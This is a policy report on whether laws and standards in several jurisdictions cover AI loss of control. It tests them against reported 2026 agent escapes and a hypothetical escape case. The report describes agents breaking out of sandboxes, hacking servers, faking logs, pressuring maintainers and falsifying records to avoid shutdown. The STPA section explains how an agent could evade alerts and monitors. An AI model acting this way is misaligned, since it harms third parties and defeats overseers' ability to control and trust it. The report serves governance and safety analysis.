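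The distinction between binding and soft law is less clear in Japan, which has no binding instrument in the survey. Its June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI for the government requires suppliers to fill in check sheets and officials to verify a system before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that people who receive guidance from a ministry understand it to mean "obey". A company hoping for government contracts may well follow such guidance more carefully than a vague statute elsewhere. Still, none of Japan's provisions on assessing risks before release mentions loss of control.

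Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy and public services. Britain also has one of the world's best-known AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and checks whether companies' safeguards work. In one set of tests in summer 2026, the institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

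The institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and can't compel a company to change or withhold a model, whatever the tests show. Britain has twelve binding provisions in the survey, but all are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

The institute's work didn't dwindle after January 2025, which suggests that Britain's adoption plan didn't divert attention from loss of control. The plan might help explain why the government still hasn't given the institute legal powers, but it can't be the original reason, because the institute already lacked them when it published its approach to evaluations in February 2024. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

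### Three declarations in 2026

Governments changed their language faster in international declarations than in their laws. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that 88 countries, including the United States and China, supported the summit's declaration. The participants wrote in the preamble that AI fulfils its promise "only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). They also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for giving more countries access to basic AI resources. *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the participants saw "unprecedented potential" in wide-scale adoption.

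This is a clear example of the diffusion framing, and poorer countries understandably fear missing out. On trust and safety, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) highlights a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. The collection could include a good test of whether a model resists shutdown, but nobody would be required to run it.

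The tone had changed by September, when leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The following month in Dublin, Henna Virkkunen repeated the declaration's words about human direction, oversight and control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among its backers.

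The leaders asked companies to include mandatory testing before deployment in their own safety protocols. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members were to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No government promised to pass a law. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) welcomed the idea of an international institution as an excellent first step but called for binding oversight.

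Signing a declaration is a poor guide to a country's domestic law. South Africa's president signed the call, although the country is the only jurisdiction where Schwab and colleagues found no relevant provision of any kind. Its government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April. Korea, which has binding duties for developers, was not on the list of signatories published on 21 September.

The Paris Call of 9 November uses both vocabularies. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories say they aim to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on dangerous misuse and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". The signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic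 and Microsoft.

The signatories also promise to comply strictly, throughout a model's life cycle, with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The practical effect will depend on those authorities. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, developers already have duties under the AI Act. In Canada, a voluntary code has had little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it, according to a Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. Some of those developers have now signed the Paris Call, so Canadian officials could at least hold them to that promise.

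Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February and signed the call for control in September. They may have changed their minds after the summer's escapes, or they may simply have signed what each host presented. A government can talk about diffusion at one meeting and control at the next, so its vocabulary is not a fixed trait that determines its laws. Of the three texts, the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, endorsed only the New Delhi declaration.

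### What counting can show about cause

Neither dataset measures how keen governments are on AI adoption, so neither can be used to test for crowding out by checking whether keener governments write less, or less binding, law on loss of control. Schwab and colleagues deliberately studied only rules for reducing risk, leaving out policies on computing power, skills and industrial strategy. Researchers could add a measure of enthusiasm for adoption, but with only twenty jurisdictions, chosen for variety and not at random, one unusual case such as the Emirates could easily determine the result.

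The survey is more useful for testing one rival explanation, that countries without frontier developers have little reason to regulate models. This may well explain why most of the twenty countries impose no binding duties on developers, but it can't explain why Korea does and Japan doesn't, since neither has a frontier developer.

Existing institutions may explain more. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in AI governance. About four in five were older than their AI responsibilities, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. The researchers hypothesize that governments regulate the people their existing institutions can already reach. A central bank, for instance, can instruct the banks it licenses but not a foreign AI laboratory.

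This looks very like crowding out through divided ministries, and the two would be hard to distinguish in a table of provisions, but the order of events differs. If a government assigns AI to its banking supervisor because it thinks of AI as a tool for banks, the framing partly explains the rules that follow. The framing explains very little if the supervisor would have written the same rules anyway because banks are the only firms it supervises. Counting finished texts can't separate these possibilities, but minutes, drafts and interviews could help.

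The survey's best evidence that industrial aims have limited the scope of regulation is its interview with the Canadian expert. The expert didn't expect Canada to adopt a general AI law, and attributed the country's preference for sector rules to commercialisation being a policy priority. This is one anonymous person's opinion, though, and it concerns general AI law rather than loss of control in particular.

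Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills with mandatory duties for developers, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary approaches. Governments with an industry to protect may be more cautious about burdening it. But none of the four bills has passed, and drafting a strict bill is much easier for a government than enacting one. Schwab and colleagues say their mapping raises the question but cannot answer it.

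The MIT team is similarly careful about its rankings. It suggests that some risks get more coverage because they have been discussed for longer or fit existing legal concepts. Both explanations apply to privacy. Legislation would probably rarely cover a model that disables its own shutdown script, even if no government had ever launched an adoption programme, because that risk is newer to the discussion and doesn't fit existing legal concepts.

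Following the same governments over time would be a better use of this kind of data than ranking them once. A researcher could count the provisions on loss of control before and after each adoption programme, separate the binding ones from the rest, and compare the trend with the trend in provisions on weapons. If the number of weapons provisions kept rising after a programme began while the number on loss of control stalled, crowding out would become a much more plausible explanation. AGORA's dated documents would be a natural place to start, once someone has shown that a language model can reliably recognise when a law addresses loss of control.

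## Do technical standards leave room for loss of control?

Legislators usually describe safety duties in general terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible but doesn't specify how fast a person must be able to react. Committees of engineers settle such questions in technical standards, and companies tend to design their products around the standard instead of the statute. If a standard leaves out a risk, companies may never test for it, even when the law covers it.

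Most of the relevant standards assume that an AI system has a known purpose and that a person can step in when something goes wrong. A careful developer could use many of them to look for loss-of-control risks, but they mostly rely on the developer to think of those risks.

### How voluntary standards gain legal force

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. If the Commission finds that the finished standard meets the law's requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with those requirements, so an official who thinks the standard leaves out a danger has to make that case against a company that fully met it.

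The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. But the ten subjects in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) all concern high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for models so that it can first test the code of practice. Article 55, the binding European duty closest to loss of control, therefore has no harmonised standard. This may be better for now, because the code explicitly mentions loss of control and a hurried standard might not.

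China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. A recommended standard can still be hard to avoid if officials use it to decide who may launch a product, as they do with TC260's security requirements for generative AI services. The committee issued these requirements as a technical document in 2024 and turned them into a GB/T standard in 2025. Providers assess their services against them before filing with the CAC.

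In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary frameworks, which can acquire legal force in several ways. A government agency can write one into a contract, so a supplier who ignores it risks losing the work. State laws can also refer to standards. Texas's AI law protects some companies that find their own violations, provided they substantially follow NIST's generative AI profile, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards. If someone sues a developer for negligence after an AI system escapes, the court can treat NIST's advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though a developer that followed it could still lose.

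### Europe's product standards

The Commission's June 2025 request gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks to deliver all ten subjects. It replaced a 2023 request that had already run into long delays. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard:

| Standard | State in late 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July, cited in October | A company supplies a system, or uses its own, for an intended purpose |
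| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft, sent out for comment in May | An intended purpose and foreseeable misuse |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Draft; German comment period ended in October | Usually, a person able to intervene |

EN 18286 changes little for now, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that "this standard changes everything." Its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, but the duty it supports doesn't begin until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council chose that delay partly because standards were late, so slow work on standards helped determine when Europe's stop-button rule begins.

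CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. A draft that does well at the comment stage can now skip the final vote, and JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard might therefore be published without a test of shutdown resistance, even if an expert asked for one in the comments.

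The work is also hard for outsiders to follow. The German standards body charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In November the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

#### Risk management

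JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public could comment, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The version that went out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is based on product safety. A provider identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, reduces the risk and decides whether what remains is acceptable. Like Article 14, the draft focuses on the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

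An escaped model fits this scheme awkwardly. The drafters define misuse as use outside the intended purpose that results from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. When a model leaves its test environment to finish a task, nobody is misusing it in this sense. The provider could still list escape as a hazard, because the draft's scope doesn't exclude it and the process covers a system's life cycle from conception onwards.

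Other parts of the draft make this less likely. The provider must estimate probabilities, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often models resist shutdown. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which doesn't necessarily include experimental research, and it could easily argue that tests for deliberate underperformance are still experimental. The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the acceptable level to the provider.

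The draft also repeats the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm such as a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. A model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else probably wouldn't qualify.

#### Quality management and human oversight

The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), looks more promising because its examples include a system that a company builds and deploys for internal use. But the company must be using the system for its intended purpose, and the AI Act duty behind the standard applies only to high-risk systems. The standard would therefore cover an in-house tool for screening job applicants, but probably not a general model that its developer is still testing. A quality management system also mainly shows whether a company has procedures and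 follows them, not whether those procedures address the right risks.

The human oversight draft comes closest to addressing loss of control. According to DIN's contents list, the person in charge needs functions to disregard, override or reverse what the system does and to move it to a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded staff and people's tendency to trust machines too much. Another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A system that blocks fraudulent card payments within milliseconds would be an example.

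So the drafters don't assume that a person can always step in. But the headings suggest that they were thinking more about the limits of human speed and attention than about a system that works against its overseer. Neither moving a system to a safe state nor pressing Article 14's stop button would affect copies on other companies' servers.

The Commission asked the drafters to foster the "development, use, and uptake of AI" while ensuring a high level of protection, which gives some support to the idea of crowding out. But it also asked them to follow the EU's general framework for product law, which dates from 2008 and more likely explains the focus on intended purpose. Treating AI as a product probably narrowed these standards, and that could have happened without any wish to promote its use.

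### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

Two international standards from 2023 are broader. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as policies, responsibilities and regular reviews, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk by adapting ISO's general approach to risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

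That definition lets an organisation start from its own goals. If a developer's main objective is to release a stronger model before its rivals do, a three-month safety test counts as a source of risk. Under the standards, organisations should also consider effects on people and society, but they have a lot of freedom to decide which effects to examine.

European officials have been wary of relying on international standards. The European Commission lets JTC 21 base its work on them only if they are compatible with the AI Act, and the risk management draft is explicitly not meant for risks to organisations themselves. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) warns companies that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's quality management duties as written.

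A certificate is therefore weak evidence about loss of control. An auditor can confirm that a developer reviews its risks every year without finding out whether its model will shut down when told to. More specific documents may help. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, lists 48 standards that were still under development in July, including international guidance on human oversight and on the risks of generative AI.

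### NIST's framework and agents

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework leaves more room for loss of control than the European drafts do. It advises that when a system poses unacceptable risk, including catastrophic risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risk is manageable, as quoted in the Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues. It also calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. A developer could apply both recommendations to a model it has not released. But the framework is voluntary, and the developer decides which risks are unacceptable.

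In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including invented facts, leaks of private data and help with chemical or biological weapons. NIST limited the list to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was defensible at the time, but the same principle is now a reason to include loss of control, because agents broke out of tests and into real companies in the summer of 2026.

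In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the security of AI agents, including models that pursue misaligned objectives when nobody has attacked them. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards, partly so that people could adopt agents with confidence. Its work therefore covers both adoption and misalignment, as does the White House's AI Action Plan. The request for comments could lead to useful tests, but it doesn't oblige developers to run any.

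### TC260's tests and its report on agents

The Chinese requirements for generative AI services have more practical force than NIST's framework, but most of their tests concern content. TC260 lists 31 risks, such as illegal material, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. Providers check samples of their training data and of the model's answers. In the 2024 version, TC260 also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no tests for these abilities.

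In 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety China, summarises the report. The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, belongs to TC260's new working group on AI safety. TC260 identified 11 threats to how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. Most are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread through a system.

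The committee also recommended limits on agents' behaviour and autonomy, and ways to intervene in a system. The newsletter interprets this as some concern about losing human control. The evidence for that is modest, since anyone running a warehouse robot would want the same measures. Still, they would help with both kinds of loss of control. For example, withholding a password from an agent stops it from deleting a database by mistake, and also makes escape harder if the agent is deceptive.

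TC260 proposed eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. One of the six covers security testing. If the standard only requires testers to check whether an agent respects its permissions during an ordinary task, they will miss an agent that behaves well because it recognises the test. TC260 describes this behaviour in its Framework 3.0, so the drafters have good reason to have the standard cover it.

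Standards could also reach Chinese laboratories through ethics review. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they go ahead. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write supporting standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills. If those standards cover whether a general model could evade its developer's control, committees would have to consider that risk long before the filing rules apply.

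China's final rules on companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026, no longer require a human to take over when a user threatens suicide. Companies need only take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety China describes the dropped requirements as difficult for industry to meet at scale. That is probably true of a service handling millions of conversations at once, and it would be just as true of a company trying to supervise millions of agents by hand.

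### Accidents as failures of control

STAMP is a school of engineering that treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. Its practitioners look for inadequate control, whereas many safety methods focus on finding the component that broke. A controller, such as a human operator, sends commands to a process and uses sensors to track what the process is doing. If the operator's mental picture of the process is wrong or a command arrives late, an accident can happen even though every part works.

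STPA is the method for analysing hazards in this way. Barrett and colleagues, a different group from the Berkeley one, apply it to AI in their STAMP/STPA paper. An analyst takes four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back.
3. Ask when giving, delaying or omitting each command would be unsafe.
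4. Work out how each of those situations could arise.

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent fix bugs overnight. The engineer on call gets an hourly summary of the agent's activity and can revoke its access. The loss to prevent is a break-in at another company, and the hazardous state is the agent holding a password it doesn't need. The agent takes 20 minutes after finding a password to log in elsewhere, and the engineer takes 10 minutes to read a summary and act.

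If the agent finds the password just after a summary goes out, the engineer revokes its access 70 minutes later, which is 50 minutes too late, even though nothing has malfunctioned. This arrangement would meet a standard that only required a stop button, but an analyst using STPA would notice the delay. The company could then send an immediate alert whenever the agent opens a password file, leaving the engineer 10 minutes to spare. The analyst might also notice that revoking the agent's access doesn't stop background programs it has already started.

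The method is less reliable if the agent can predict what the engineer will notice. Unlike a faulty thermostat, the agent can choose its outputs to get a particular result. It might read the company's monitoring code, take the password from a file that doesn't trigger an alert, and write an innocent-looking summary. An analyst can list "the summary is false" as a possible cause, and the usual remedy is a second, independent source of information, but the agent may learn about that too. The company also can't easily confirm that the remedy works if the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Any new permission the agent acquires also gives it a route that isn't on the analyst's diagram.

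Chinese experiments suggest this is a practical worry. According to AI Safety China, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile found that agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Eight of the ten frontier models tested had misalignment rates above 65%, although the researchers used dilemmas in which an agent could complete its task only by acting maliciously. A team including a dean at Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate. If that pattern holds, STPA will become less reliable as agents improve, unless analysts treat the agent as a possible adversary.

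Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to address alignment, and they regard the method's use for AGI as an open question. They analyse a simple control system in operation and leave multi-agent and self-improving systems for later.

The researcher Gomez has proposed treating loss of control as a harm in itself. An analyst who adopted this proposal would add loss of control to the list of losses, so an AI escape that hurt nobody would still count as an accident. This would be a simple way to correct the European definition of a serious incident.

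### The Berkeley profile

Barrett and colleagues wrote the Berkeley profile to extend existing standards to general models. It keeps the structure of NIST's framework and adds guidance for developers of large models. Companies can also use the guidance alongside ISO/IEC 23894. The profile lists losing understanding and control of an AI system among the factors that could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The January 2025 version covers in more detail models that deliberately underperform or can detect that they are being tested.

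Two of their recommendations would fill gaps in the European risk management draft. The first is that developers should keep track of important risks even if they can't yet measure them, so they wouldn't drop shutdown resistance for lack of a failure rate. The second is that developers should increase a model's scale gradually and decide whether to proceed before each major stage of development, as well as before release. A developer following this advice would consider loss of control before starting a large training run, when the model may not yet have a customer or intended purpose.

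The profile suggests that standards of this type can cover loss of control without much redesign, since NIST's framework already included steps for stopping development and deactivating systems. The profile's own coverage is incomplete. In January 2025 it still listed AI agents as a topic for future versions, and it let developers set their own limits on acceptable risk.

The profile is also voluntary guidance from a university, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with any law. It could still matter in an American court. If a developer's model hid its abilities during a safety test, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody had thought to check for this, because published guidance has recommended such checks since at least January 2025.

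## What happens when one escape is put through each law?

Several AI agents acted outside their tests in the summer of 2026, so these laws and standards can now be checked against real events. The incidents did little lasting damage, which matters because most duties to report an AI incident begin only after somebody is harmed.

### The summer's incidents

The most serious incident involved the American developer OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to have no internet access got online in July and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. A few refused to join in, and one called the others'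 behaviour "clearly unethical".

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets among the things the agents reached. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed any software it shipped. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alerts led to an investigation.

Later that month, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code,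 and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI says this wasn't a sandbox escape, because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. They had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so an agent would think it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their targets were real.

Less is known about the third incident, in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the public internet during a security test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an American start-up, Frontier Security, was running the test. The Straits Times describes the sandbox as AISI's, so the start-up may have been using one that AISI built. People disagree about whether to blame the model or the way the testers configured the sandbox. The OECD's incident database entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK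 Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), mentions a configuration flaw and no direct harm.

### One case and six questions

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that it plans to release in six months. The agent leaves its test environment, enters a haulage company's server, copies a few files and edits its own log to hide what it did. Ten days later the developer finds out and shuts the agent down. Nobody gets hurt, and the haulage company spends $50,000 checking its systems.

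Suppose also that the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, earns over $500 million a year, and already sells other models in all the places discussed here. These assumptions favour the laws, several of which would not cover a smaller company.

The agent was out of control under the European code's definition, but not under the stricter one in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, because the developer regained control easily. A government that adopted the stricter definition would have to handle this case as something other than loss of control.

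The table gives each regime's answers to six questions, and treats Europe's high-risk rules as if they had already begun to apply.

| Rules | Is the system covered? | Is the developer? | Is the moment? | Does the event trigger a duty? | What must the developer do? | Can anyone order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | No, it has no such use yet | No | No | No | Nothing | No |
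| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Possibly, if the developer signed the code | Report to the AI Office and review the risk | Yes for released models, disputed for this one |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if hiding the intrusion counts as dangerous deception | Report to the state within 15 days | No |
| Chinese rules | Only by a non-binding policy on agents | Yes, as a network operator | Not by the release rules | Possibly, as a network security failure | Deal with the security failure | Officials can hold up the later launch |
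| Korea's AI act | Yes, if it is state of the art and could have severe effects | Yes | Probably | No | Keep assessing and managing risks | Not the safety institute |
| New South Wales framework | Not until a state agency wants it | No | No | No | Nothing | An agency can refuse to use it |

### Europe and the end of testing

Whether Europe's rules for general-purpose models apply at the moment of escape may depend on what else the developer was doing with the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the research exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company puts an AI system into use, even if only its own staff use it. To make a model useful, a developer normally builds it into a system with tools and permissions. Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its provider has put such a system into service, so the duties for general-purpose models would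 then apply.

So if the developer's engineers were already writing code with the agent, the exemption may have ended before the escape. Companies often use a model internally before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. If the agent had only run in tests, the exemption would probably still hold. Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't cover an agent meant to become a product.

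Pistillo calls the question open, and the argument depends heavily on a recital. But the argument gives the AI Office a better basis for regulating unreleased models than Article 2(8) alone suggests.

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by harm, such as serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition leaves out near misses. A $50,000 clean-up probably doesn't count as serious property damage, but if the copied files included customers' personal data, a lawyer could argue that the escape breached fundamental-rights obligations. The code also sets its signatories a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which may well include a break-in by a signatory's own agent.

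In a real case last spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and made about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the company filed the report although nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. Without harm there is no obvious deadline, so it is hard to say whether a report is late. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing, so the Commission has at least removed one reason for companies to keep quiet.

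### California's answer

Californian officials have already applied SB 53 to an incident very like the standard case. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody was injured, and SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

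The second reason is doubtful. SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation was testing hacking. Snow also spoke 16 days before the research group METR published its findings on the breach, including that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state might have answered differently with that evidence, though it would still have had to find a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in the standard case also edits its log, so a cautious developer should report the escape.

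If the developer did report, it would have to explain why the incident qualified and say whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The haulage company could also report, because the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts confidential reports from the public.

Legislators amended SB 53 so that some kinds of incident are reportable only if they actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep a kill switch and pay for yearly outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but according to Goryachev, the company asked legislators in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

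The breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but California could still act against OpenAI. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the breach, and the lawsuit that Linford describes followed in November.

### China, Korea and New South Wales

China's release rules don't apply to a private test, and its May 2026 policy on agents isn't binding. The Cybersecurity Law is the most likely source of a binding duty, if officials accept that a developer whose own agent breaks out has failed to secure its network.

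Korea has nearly the opposite problem. Its developers have enforceable duties to manage risk, probably even before release, but its AI act provides no channel for them to report incidents. Schwab and colleagues found only one Korean provision on reporting AI incidents, in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A draft notice for developers above the compute threshold was out for consultation in the summer and may close part of this gap.

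The New South Wales framework's questions about deception and shutdown would suit this case well, but nobody has to ask them until a state agency considers using the agent.

### Why harmless escapes go unreported

A few months before the summer's escapes, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Five warranted escalation and two an alert, and the team discarded the other three. They also compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53.

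They found that both laws mostly wait for confirmed harm. The exception they identify is SB 53's clause on deception, which explains why so much of California's answer turns on whether the agent's edited log counts. Their own framework would escalate any loss of developer control at once, whatever the damage. They took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that a duty before harm is justified if three conditions hold:

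- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage.

The standard case clearly meets the first and third conditions. The developer knows its agent got out but can't see what it did on the haulage company's server, while the haulage company can see an intruder but doesn't know about the test. The second condition is harder to establish because most escapes so far have ended without severe harm, so a regulator would have to justify the duty by what a more capable agent might do next time.

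Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that assess incidents one at a time. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or hundreds. European rules require financial firms to group computer failures that share a cause. SB 53 has no such provision, so a developer with 30 small escapes from the same faulty sandbox could judge each too minor to report.

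The exercise is limited because it covers only ten incidents, and the researchers judged them against their own criteria. Their one loss-of-control incident also shows how hard the escalation rule is to apply. A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, much as AISI's agent put pressure on a maintainer. The researchers classed the incident only as an alert, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

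### What ordinary law already covers

Hugging Face treated the intrusion as a break-in, which is a familiar legal problem. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent. Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. But prosecutors generally have to show that a person knowingly or intentionally entered a computer without permission, and the developer in the standard case wanted its agent to stay contained. Even the agent's apparent reasoning might not help prosecutors prove intent. In another test, OpenAI says, a model attacked a real website because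 its address matched the name of a fictional target.

Cyber-incident reporting would help more, but officials would mainly learn about the victim. The haulage company may have to report a data breach if the agent copied personal data, but perhaps nobody has to report anything if it copied only delivery schedules. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI incident with no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may not trigger any of the reporting channels that governments borrow from older laws. India has adapted one such channel by adding AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

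Negligence law doesn't require intent. The haulage company would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. Hugging Face would have good evidence for such a claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests. A team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI also concedes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

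The haulage company has a weaker case, because it doesn't know about any earlier warnings and would need a court to make the developer disclose them. It also has only $50,000 to recover, which might not cover its legal fees. A product liability claim would be weaker still, because the EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software that companies supply commercially, and this developer hasn't supplied the agent to anyone.

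### The case for technology-neutral law

Despite these gaps, there is a strong argument for relying on laws that don't mention AI. Such laws apply to what happened and who was responsible, so nobody has to decide whether a model is general-purpose, frontier or superintelligent. The haulage company has the same claim even if the developer used 10^24 operations rather than 10^27, earned nothing last year, or never planned to sell the agent. Those facts could take the developer outside SB 53 or Article 55.

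The summer's incidents strengthen the argument, because developers weren't always the ones running the agents. AISI, a government body, and Frontier Security, a start-up, were both testing other organisations' models. SB 53 and Article 55 place duties on developers and providers, so they largely don't cover careless testers, while negligence law applies to anyone who runs an agent carelessly.

Ordinary law also relies on courts and police with long experience of break-ins, and victims have a reason to report them. Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI did. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the German wiki. Legislators who write AI-specific rules must decide which incidents to cover and may choose badly, as California arguably did by tying most reports to injury. A general duty not to damage other people's computers doesn't require that choice.

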